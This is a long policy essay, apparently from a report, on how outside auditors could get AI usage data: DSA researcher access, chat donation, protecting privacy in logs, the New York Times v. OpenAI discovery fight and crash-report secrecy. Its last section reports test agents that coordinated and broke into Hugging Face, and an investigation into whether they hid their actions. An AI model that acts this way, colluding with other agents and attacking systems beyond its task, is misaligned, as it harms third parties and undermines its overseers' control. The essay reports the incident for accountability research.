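In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads its users saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why each ad had reached them. About 16,000 people installed it. Their copies provided information about how advertisers had targeted their ads, which Facebook's ad library did not show. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop and to delete their data. They refused, and on 3 August 2021 the company disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project. The ban also cut them off from Facebook's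 official research tools. Edelson and McCoy had worked on the audit of undeclared political ads described earlier, which had finished collecting data six months before the ban.

Facebook said that the extension broke its rule against scraping and gathered information about people who had not agreed to it. It also cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Two days after Facebook banned the researchers, an FTC official wrote to the company that the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook was entitled to raise privacy concerns, but it should not have decided whether a study of its own conduct was safe.

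The closure of CrowdTangle affected many more people. Journalists and researchers used this Meta tool to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, until Meta shut it in August 2024, less than three months before the US election. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes its replacement, the Meta Content Library, as free but strict about institutional affiliation. Applicants must also go through ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan. The library includes view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked, so approved academics may be better off, but most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

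Meta recently agreed to new protections for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, subject to court approval. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will establish whether these protections work if outsiders can't get the data, a question that will also matter for AI.

Prices can exclude researchers as effectively as bans. At the end of 2024, X charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 a month for a million. On the $5,000 plan, collecting the 10 million records needed to measure a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 records would take ten months and cost $50,000. Reddit charged 24 cents per 1,000 requests, or about $12,000 a year for a project making 50 million requests a year. Burnat and Davidson found that Reddit's programme for researchers had approved about 34% of the applications whose outcomes were public, though these may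 not be typical.

Some companies also ask to see a study before publication. Burnat and Davidson consider mandatory review incompatible with the DSA's access rules. They found reports that Reddit required it, but not enough documentation to confirm that the requirement applied to everyone.

The "accountability paradox" is the claim that platforms have restricted outside access while relying more on AI. The evidence for it is eight pairs of AI launches and access restrictions between 2018 and 2024, each supposedly less than six months apart. This is weak evidence, because platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would have one nearby. One pair is also in the wrong order, since X ended free access in February 2023 and launched Grok that November. The comparison between researchers and commercial customers is more convincing. Reddit restricted researchers' access while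 supplying data to companies such as OpenAI, so privacy can't have been its only concern.

### The DSA's vetted-researcher procedure

Under the DSA, national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators, rather than platforms, decide who gets access to non-public data. The European Commission (2025) set out the procedure in a regulation.

1. A researcher applies through an EU website. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to protect the data, and commit to publishing her results free of charge. Her project must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections or public health, or a platform's efforts to reduce one.
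2. She describes the data she wants and explains why she needs it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help applicants, but she can also ask for data that a catalogue omits, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency.
3. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides within 80 working days, or later if it gives reasons. The researcher may apply through her own country's coordinator, whose assessment is only advisory. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025) notes that this Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated.
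4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and conditions of access. The platform may have to transfer the data or let the researcher analyse it in a secure environment.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the law, lists only two permitted grounds: the platform doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Including the coordinator's answer, this stage can take up to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver*.
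6. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can refuse. Otherwise mediation must begin within 20 working days and end within another 40. If it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial interests may justify stricter conditions on access, but not automatic refusal. This is a major improvement on a system in which Facebook could end a project by closing accounts.

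The deadlines, however, are too long for AI records. If every stage takes its full time, the platform doesn't have to deliver anything for nearly eight months, and many AI logs last only 30 days. An application should therefore stop the deletion of the requested records, at least until the coordinator has decided.

The procedure also favours platforms in disputes. A platform can request changes and then mediation, but a rejected researcher has neither option. She can apply again or go to court, possibly in a country whose law she doesn't know.

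### How the first applications have fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first rejections. On 28 October 2025, the day the website opened, their team applied for TikTok data about paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They received the refusal on 19 February 2026.

The application failed on five of seven criteria. The Irish regulator found too little evidence of the team's independence from commercial interests, its security measures and its need for data from the chosen period. It also wanted a clearer account of how the team would publish results without exposing personal data. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they failed to prove that they were eligible because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts.

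Two members of the team had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept some of the blame for applying before the regulators had published guidance, and they consider strict safeguards appropriate for such sensitive data. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case brought by the whole university, with help from its lawyers, security staff and data protection staff, though few small organisations have such people to spare.

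Researchers have submitted far fewer applications than the regulator's survey suggested. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on* reports that 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first 12 months. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At that pace, the first year's total would be about 88. People often overstate their plans in surveys, and the paperwork has probably also discouraged some researchers.

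No coordinator had approved an application by mid-September, nearly 11 months after the procedure opened. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute. Coordinators were asking applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval.

The delay affects research on AI too. In October 2025 the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch requested data on whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reduce traffic to other websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe AlgorithmWatch as already using vetted access, but if Weller was right, it was still waiting for approval in September.

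Access to public data is faster, but it depends on the platform, which handles applications itself. In another conference report, Bruns notes that X rejects about three quarters of applications while TikTok approves about three quarters. The Commission's decision against X should limit such refusals. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject applicants because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract.

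### What the law opens at AI companies

ChatGPT's designation will bring OpenAI into this system by January 2027. The company will have to publish a data catalogue, and vetted researchers will be able to request internal data about risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest studying how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. They also argue that ordinary chats may belong to a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, even though the designation is based on the search function. If regulators agree, a study of ChatGPT's medical answers could qualify as research on public health. The Irish regulator would probably make that decision, because OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company.

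Article 40 may also cover AI features inside other designated services, such as Grok on X and AI Overviews in Google Search. It does not cover a separate chatbot that has not been designated, even if the chatbot gives dangerous answers.

The AI Act gives authorities much stronger powers. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or its source code. For high-risk systems, Article 21 will let national authorities request the automatic logs that a provider controls.

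Independent researchers get no comparable right to data. Burnat and Davidson call the Act's approach to research access indirect. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks, but a researcher can't use either route to demand logs for her own study.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing and publication, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access helps evaluators find out what a model can do, but it doesn't let them see what the model told other users.

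### Three routes to usage data

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes three ways to learn how people use chatbots: users can donate their chats, companies can publish statistics, or companies can share records with researchers.

He gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions after tests found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections. Without usage data, nobody outside Google could tell whether this had prevented much misinformation or mainly made it harder for people to learn about elections.

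Donation raises the fewest privacy problems because users choose what to share. Companies could make donating easier with a "Share your data with researchers" option, and researchers can collect chats through browser extensions without the company's help. But as with WildChat, donors may not be typical users.

Transparency reports also pose little privacy risk, though readers have to trust the company's methods. Nicholas wants them to cover high-risk uses such as health and education, with specialists advising on which figures would be useful.

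Direct sharing could be the most informative option, but it also exposes the most data. Nicholas doubts that technical protections will always be enough to justify it and recommends starting with pilots. Companies also worry about embarrassment, and that a competitor could copy their model by using a large set of its answers.

Even complete chats leave some questions open. For example, a chat in which someone asks for an email requesting an overdue payment may not show whether the sender is a creditor or a scammer. Still, of the three routes, only direct sharing can give outsiders a random sample, which they could also use to check a company's transparency report.

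### Research without the company's consent

Researchers can do some studies without anything from the company by using chats that people have donated. WildChat has about a million such conversations, and ShareChat has about 143,000. The 19 participants in the study of delusional conversations supplied more than 390,000 messages.

Collecting more donated chats does not remove the bias. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and has seriously harmed 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. If 2% of the harmed users donate their chats but only 0.1% of the others do, the collection will contain 20 harmed users and about 1,000 others. Serious harm will seem about 20 times as common as it is. If the harmed users are too embarrassed to donate, the collection may contain none of them. Researchers usually can't tell whether harmed users are overrepresented or missing.

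Test accounts let researchers choose the questions. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, an American research collaboration, put 26 questions about voting to five models. Its reviewers judged about half of the 130 answers inaccurate. The test showed that the models were unreliable on those questions, but not how many voters had received wrong answers. The testers also reached the models through APIs, whereas a company's own app may add instructions or safeguards. A new account also lacks the history that could influence a real user's answers.

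The third method is to count outputs that are already public. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so outsiders could collect them.

| Who counted | Images examined or estimated | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European nonprofit | About 20,000 images from the week after Christmas | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
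| The New York Times | 4.4 million images over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images over 11 days | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |

The counts differ mainly because they covered different dates and used different definitions. The Times counted only images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted images of men and children and included swimwear in its definition. The Center did not examine users' requests, so its total includes invented people as well as real people who had not consented. Sampling error explains little of the difference, because the 65% figure comes from a random sample of 20,000 and has a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

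Its estimate of 23,000 for children is less precise. That total implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure is appalling, and it would have been very hard to establish if Grok had delivered the images privately.

All three counts leave out images that users made privately in Grok's own app. If people were bolder in private, the public images would understate the problem. Relying on public outputs also fails for most chatbots, since they post nothing publicly, and a company can prevent this kind of study by making outputs private.

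### Four levels of access

An AI archive should give people access according to what they need to check. The following levels combine parts of the existing systems but set shorter deadlines.

| Level | Data | Deadline | Appeal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Incident entries, usage totals, failure rates, log roots and the archive's change log | Immediate, with no application | Complaint to the regulator about missing or wrong entries | Unrestricted |
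| Vetted researcher | Random samples and flagged chats, in a secure environment | Decision in 40 working days, data within another 20 | Researcher or company can go to an independent panel, which has 20 working days | No company approval; the company has 10 working days to point out personal data or security holes |
| Incident investigator | Full logs of one incident, internal documents, staff interviews and the old system for reruns | Deletion stops within 24 hours; access within 5 working days | Company can ask a court to narrow access, but the records stay preserved | Public report within six months, stating what the regulator withheld and why |
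| Regulator | Any relevant record, including internal tests | Set in each order | Courts | Decisions, plus yearly figures on requests, refusals and delays |

Researchers could get a decision in half the DSA's time because most would use the same random sample. Goanta and Iamnitchi had to justify a custom dataset they had never seen. The regulator could assess the risks of a standard sample once and then concentrate on the applicant. One approval could also cover several studies, which would reduce the queue in Ireland.

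Vetting should depend on whether applicants can protect the data and have a serious public-interest project, whoever employs them. The DSA's rule on affiliation excludes most journalists, who were among CrowdTangle's main users. Including them would bring more applications and require some difficult judgements about who counts as a journalist. A newsroom could reduce the risk to the data by working with a university or using a secure environment run by an independent body.

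The regulator should appoint incident investigators and set their terms, even if the company pays. An investigator who depends on the company for future work has a reason to avoid awkward questions. If the six-month deadline is too short for a complicated incident, the investigator should publish an interim report.

People harmed by an AI system should not have to qualify for any of these levels to see their own records. The warfarin patient could request his conversation under EU data protection law, if he lived in the EU and the company still had it. His receipt would help the company find it. He could then show it to a doctor, a newspaper or his daughter.

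### Protecting good-faith research

Researchers who don't use an official route can be banned or sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research into hate speech on the platform, partly on the ground that the Center had scraped posts. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the Center for its criticism. The Center was able to count Grok's images two years later, but a smaller group might have given up after being sued.

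In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection for people who test AI systems. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing the researchers' accounts. Nicholas also wants lawmakers to protect tools that let users donate their chats, even tools the company hasn't authorised.

Companies have a serious concern that data opened to researchers could be misused, and Burnat and Davidson accept that it has merit. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's personality quiz on Facebook gathered data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it, and a political consultancy obtained the data. An AI company also has to distinguish a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a poison from someone who wants to use the poison, and their questions may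 look identical.

Researchers' protection should depend on how they behave. They should collect no more personal data than they need, avoid disrupting the service, and report dangerous flaws before publishing the details. They should lose protection if they break these rules or sell the data.

Account bans need a different solution, because researchers have to keep their test accounts secret from the company. An independent body could keep a confidential list of the accounts. If the company closed one, the researcher could ask that body to confirm that the account was used for testing and have it restored. The company would then know about that account, but not the rest. The company should still be free to block a dangerous answer, as long as it doesn't punish the researcher for asking.

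Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. Burnat and Davidson roughly estimate that a secure environment for researchers would cost $2 million to $5 million to set up, excluding running costs. A company with hundreds of millions of users could afford several times that, and smaller companies could share an environment. Regulators also need funding for staff to review applications, since a right to data is of little use while applications wait.

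AI companies should provide the four levels of access, but they should not be able to control the deadlines and appeals, veto publication or punish good-faith research. Existing law covers parts of this. The DSA gives vetted researchers a way to obtain data from designated services, and the AI Act gives authorities access to models, documents and some logs. The safe harbours and easier donation of chats are proposals by Longpre and colleagues and by Nicholas. The four levels, their deadlines, the inclusion of journalists and the confidential list of test accounts are inferences from the platforms' restrictions and the slow start of the DSA procedure.

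## Protecting the people and secrets in the logs

Vetting can keep careless or dishonest people out of an archive, but even a trustworthy researcher would read things that users never expected a stranger to see. OpenAI (2025) told a court that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. Others ask about a custody dispute or a lump they have found. Many chats also describe someone else, such as a child or a patient, who may never have used the chatbot and has not agreed to be included in the archive.

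### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification means removing names, addresses and other details that point to a person. It often fails because the remaining details can together identify someone. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches.

The warfarin patient would be just as easy to find, even if his chat didn't contain his name. Anyone who had read his daughter's story in the newspaper could search a de-identified archive for chats from the right week that mentioned warfarin, ibuprofen and a sore back, and then read whatever else he had told the chatbot.

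AI has made this kind of re-identification easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with their names removed. The computer scientist Tianshi Li then used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications. In February 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported a method for matching anonymous profiles written by the same person. In its best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best older method, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct.

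Those people had published research or written a lot online, so the figures may not apply to a typical chatbot user. But Sidhu and colleagues also cite studies in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymized or aggregated data. An archive that keeps chats for three years has to protect them from the tools attackers will have at the end of that period, as well as today's.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

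The largest dispute over sharing chats began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They say OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles in its answers. They wanted ChatGPT users' chats to prove the second claim.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to either. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, then required it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

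OpenAI objected that users own their conversations and should decide which ones to delete. District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, as Law360 reported. The general duty to save deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the court confirmed this in October after the two sides reached an agreement. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already saved and keep saving data from accounts the publishers had flagged.

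By then the two sides were arguing about how many chats OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began de-identifying these, but in October it refused to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it and produce only the chats related to the publishers' articles.

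OpenAI's best argument was that nearly all the chats were irrelevant. The publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, would be relevant. OpenAI pointed to a case about a weight-loss app in which the judge had ordered a search for relevant chats instead of the release of all of them. It also noted that The Times had claimed reporters' privilege over some of its own AI chat logs.

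The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) replied that privacy was a pretext for withholding evidence. According to OpenAI, they also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. A better reason to want the full sample is that a keyword search can miss paraphrased articles, and the defendant would have run the search.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in November 2025. She relied on the de-identification and on an existing court order limiting who could see the data. She also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which a court had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered that sample. In December OpenAI (2025) complained that Wang had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them.

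Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an appeal ruling that protected irrelevant wiretapped conversations. Stein considered the privacy interest in chats weaker because users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning matters for archives because routinely keeping chats may itself weaken users' claim to privacy in court.

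OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, but with more than 19 billion redactions, or over 1,200 for each of the 15.4 million chats that Wang mentioned at a hearing. She called the sample "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before evidence gathering ended. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it added a filter to block reproduced text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

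In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI said it could not readily search its chats when it already had the tools to do so and a de-identified collection of 78 million chats dating from 2023. They also say that OpenAI deleted billions of chats, kept deleting them after the May order, and replaced about a tenth of the agreed sample. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat substantial copying in ChatGPT's answers as established.

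OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions by early December. It had also not decided the main copyright question by 2 November, when Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described both sides as waiting for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

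Giving the publishers' lawyers 20 million strangers' chats is a serious intrusion, as OpenAI argued. But the publishers were also right that OpenAI should not choose which chats count as evidence against it. A neutral expert could have resolved much of this dispute by searching the whole sample in a secure place and giving both sides the totals and the relevant chats.

The May order was also broader than it needed to be. The publishers' request for 120 million chats covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not include chats started and deleted in the summer of 2025. An order to keep a random sample of deleted chats, plus any that mentioned the publishers, would have protected most of the evidence while exposing far fewer people.

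### Four ways to protect chats

Redaction, summaries, noise and secure rooms each leave an auditor able to answer different questions.

| Protection | What an auditor can still learn | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | What the chatbot said, if the important details remain | Any fact that the redaction tool removed |
| Summaries made by a model | Which subjects and problems are common | Whether a particular answer was correct |
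| Added statistical noise | How common a frequent failure is, and whether it is increasing | Rare failures and all individual chats |
| Secure room | Almost anything, if the operator allows it | The freedom to take records away and share them |

**Redaction** can remove too little and too much at the same time. If 20 million chats contain 2 million names and a tool catches 99% of them, 20,000 names remain. A stricter tool would catch more but also remove harmless words. The publishers complained that even the second version of OpenAI's sample hid their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

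The person redacting a chat needs to know what the auditor is looking for. For example, replacing "warfarin" with "blood thinner" would make the patient harder to find and still let a doctor see that the AI's answer was dangerous, but replacing it with "medicine" would hide the error.

**Summaries** let people study chats without reading them. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, uses a model to summarise each chat, leaving out private details. It groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, discards groups that are too small, and checks the remaining descriptions for personal information. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

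Clio is useful for finding out what people do with a chatbot, including things nobody thought to search for. But a summary such as "user asks about taking a painkiller with heart medicine" could describe a conversation with a correct answer or a dangerous one. The model writing the summary may also make the same mistake as the chatbot. Discarding small groups of conversations protects individuals, but removes the rare failures that an investigator may need to see. If the company runs the whole process, outsiders have to trust its instructions to the model.

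**Noise** is a small random error added to published counts to protect the people in them. Differential privacy uses a parameter, ε, to limit how much one person's data can affect the result. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so an outsider who sees the count learns very little about whether a given person is in it.

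If each person can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds to the count a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. When ε is 0.1, the distribution's scale is 1 ÷ ε, or 10, and its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14. The noise changes the count by less than 30 in 95% of cases.

Suppose 50,000 people asked about warfarin in a month, and five of them later reported going to hospital. The published count of people who asked would probably be between 49,970 and 50,030, an error of at most 0.06%. The published count of hospital visits would probably be between −25 and 35, and would be negative about 30% of the time, so an auditor could not tell five visits from none.

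If cases occur independently, a monthly count of 200 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, roughly the same as that of the noise. For smaller counts, the noise adds more uncertainty than chance does. If one person could contribute 20 chats to the count, the noise would have to be 20 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 283.

An auditor could reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 1.4 by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers. But the privacy losses would add up to a total ε of 10, which gives very weak protection. The system therefore has to limit the number of questions. A total ε budget of 1 would allow ten questions at 0.1 each.

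**Secure rooms** keep the chats in one place. Auditors send in queries or programs, and staff check the results before releasing them, because even totals can reveal a secret. For example, if an auditor counts 41 people in a town who asked about warfarin, but only 40 when men aged 71 are excluded, the auditor can tell that one 71-year-old man asked. Nicholas suggests that such "clean rooms", along with differential privacy, could reduce the risks of sharing chats with researchers.

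The publishers' experience with OpenAI is another reason for an independent body to run the room. They had to inspect the company's training data on laptops that OpenAI provided, in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

### Which audits need the chats themselves?

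Noisy totals are accurate enough to measure common failures, compare large countries, or see whether a new model gives more bad medical answers than the last one. But somebody still has to read chats to check the classifier that produces those totals.

Courts deciding one person's claim, investigators tracing the cause of an incident, and researchers studying failures with fewer than about 200 cases also need access to individual records. Most of this work can take place in a secure room. Court cases are the main exception, because both sides need a copy of the disputed chat, though they seldom need other people's chats.

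### Crash reports with the story removed

Companies also want to protect their own secrets, sometimes with good reason. Publishing the exact rules of a safety filter would help people evade it. But car crash reports in the United States show the risk of letting a company decide for itself what is secret.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes data from the reports, but companies could mark three items as confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

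Tesla withheld the narrative in nearly all its reports. Outsiders could see the city, the speed and the injuries, but often could not tell whether the Tesla had caused the crash or another driver had run into it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, generally let NHTSA publish its narratives, so an ordinary description of a crash probably gives away little to competitors.

NHTSA changed the order in June 2025, mostly to make reporting easier. Companies got five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and no longer had to report some driver-assistance crashes in which the main consequence was a towed car. They could still withhold the narrative, and Tesla did so for the first crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas.

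The three confidential items have close equivalents in AI: the model version, whether the customer was using the product as intended, and an account of what happened. Outsiders need all three to judge a company's explanation. An AI company that wants to withhold a passage should have to justify this to the regulator, which would decide whether to allow it and publish a short description of what is missing. Permission to withhold the passage should expire, perhaps after two years, because old filter rules and prompts lose most of their commercial value.

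### Would the archive become a surveillance store?

An archive that lets an auditor find every chat about warfarin would also let a police officer find every chat about abortion pills. Police already make such searches. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, detectives obtained data from Google on who had searched for the address of the house, and Colorado's Supreme Court later allowed the evidence. In October 2025 Forbes reported that federal investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the user who had entered particular ChatGPT prompts.

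Even without a police raid, some people will stop asking about their health or a violent partner if they expect strangers to read their chats. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Stored data can also end up serving a new purpose, as in the copyright case, where 20 million chats created for other reasons became evidence about newspaper articles.

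Supporters of an archive can offer four safeguards, and none is sufficient alone.

**Sampling** protects secrets better than it protects people. A 1% random sample would probably leave out any one chat, but it would include about ten chats from somebody who had 1,000. Sampling also doesn't help during the first 90 days, when the schedule proposed earlier would keep everything. That would mainly increase exposure for temporary chats and business customers' logs, since ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats are already kept until the user deletes them. Companies should keep honouring those deletions.

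**Separate custody** means another institution holds the long-term sample. The AI company could not use it for advertising or training, and a thief who broke into the company would not find it. Two institutions could each hold half of the decryption key, so that neither could read the chats without the other, though the police could still get the chats by taking a court order to both.

**Limits on police use** of the archives would have to come from legislation. American census law is a useful model because it bars the government from using a person's answers against them and protects the answers from court orders. But such protections can be withdrawn. Congress suspended the confidentiality rules during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. A ban on police use of AI archives would do little to hinder the police, since they could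 still seek a warrant for whatever the company kept for its own business.

Access logs record who searched the archive, why, and which chats they opened. With the tamper-evident methods described earlier, an employee who looked up a neighbour could not delete the record unnoticed. The custodian should publish the number of searches and have outsiders review a random selection. These measures would deter snooping but would not stop a search that the law allows.

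The surveillance objection is strong enough to rule out keeping every chat for years, but it is much weaker against a 1% sample held in separate custody and off limits to the police. If lawmakers refused to limit police use, it would be better to keep the sample for one year instead of three, even though auditors would lose some comparisons between older and newer models.

Auditors should therefore start with totals and read individual chats only when the question requires it, in a secure room that the company does not control. The DSA's rules already allow secure environments for vetted researchers, and Nicholas has proposed pilots of privacy-protecting access to chats. No AI law described here bars the police from using an audit archive. The proposals for such a ban, for narrower preservation orders, for the regulator's control over redactions and for separate custody of samples are inferences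 from the ChatGPT litigation, the crash reports and the history of the census.

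## What outside investigators could learn from OpenAI's logs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices reading the logs of agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They saw records that public archives rarely hold, including the agents' reasoning text, but OpenAI set most of the terms of their access.

The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a test of hacking skill. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer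 to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### Who set the terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they agreed with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The main terms were:

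- The investigators would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour.
- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the general terms and state whether the redactions mattered.
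- OpenAI paid no fee, although it supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators therefore could not examine why OpenAI had taken a week to notice the attack. OpenAI addressed that in its own 37-page report, published the same day as theirs, and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims.

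Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues were at least able to describe them in their own report. The instructions required each agent to solve its task in a specified way and warned that other approaches would fail.

The redactions mostly covered technical details, such as how OpenAI had trained the main model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning text, but the company let them publish only 30 verbatim, so they paraphrased others. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This disclosure is more useful than silent redaction, though readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

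### How more data changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's run, and about 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, plus all 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day of their first visit. OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the collection had the same weakness as an archive of flagged outputs, because it depended on OpenAI already knowing what to look for.

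On their second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which were about the Hugging Face attack, and found the agent that wrote the message in only three of those 15 cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a reliable estimate, since three matches are consistent with a true match rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and matched a quarter of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

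The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI kept using the existing set because collecting more would take a long time. After the 30% result, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time the transcripts came from a simple search for runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board. In all, the investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts.

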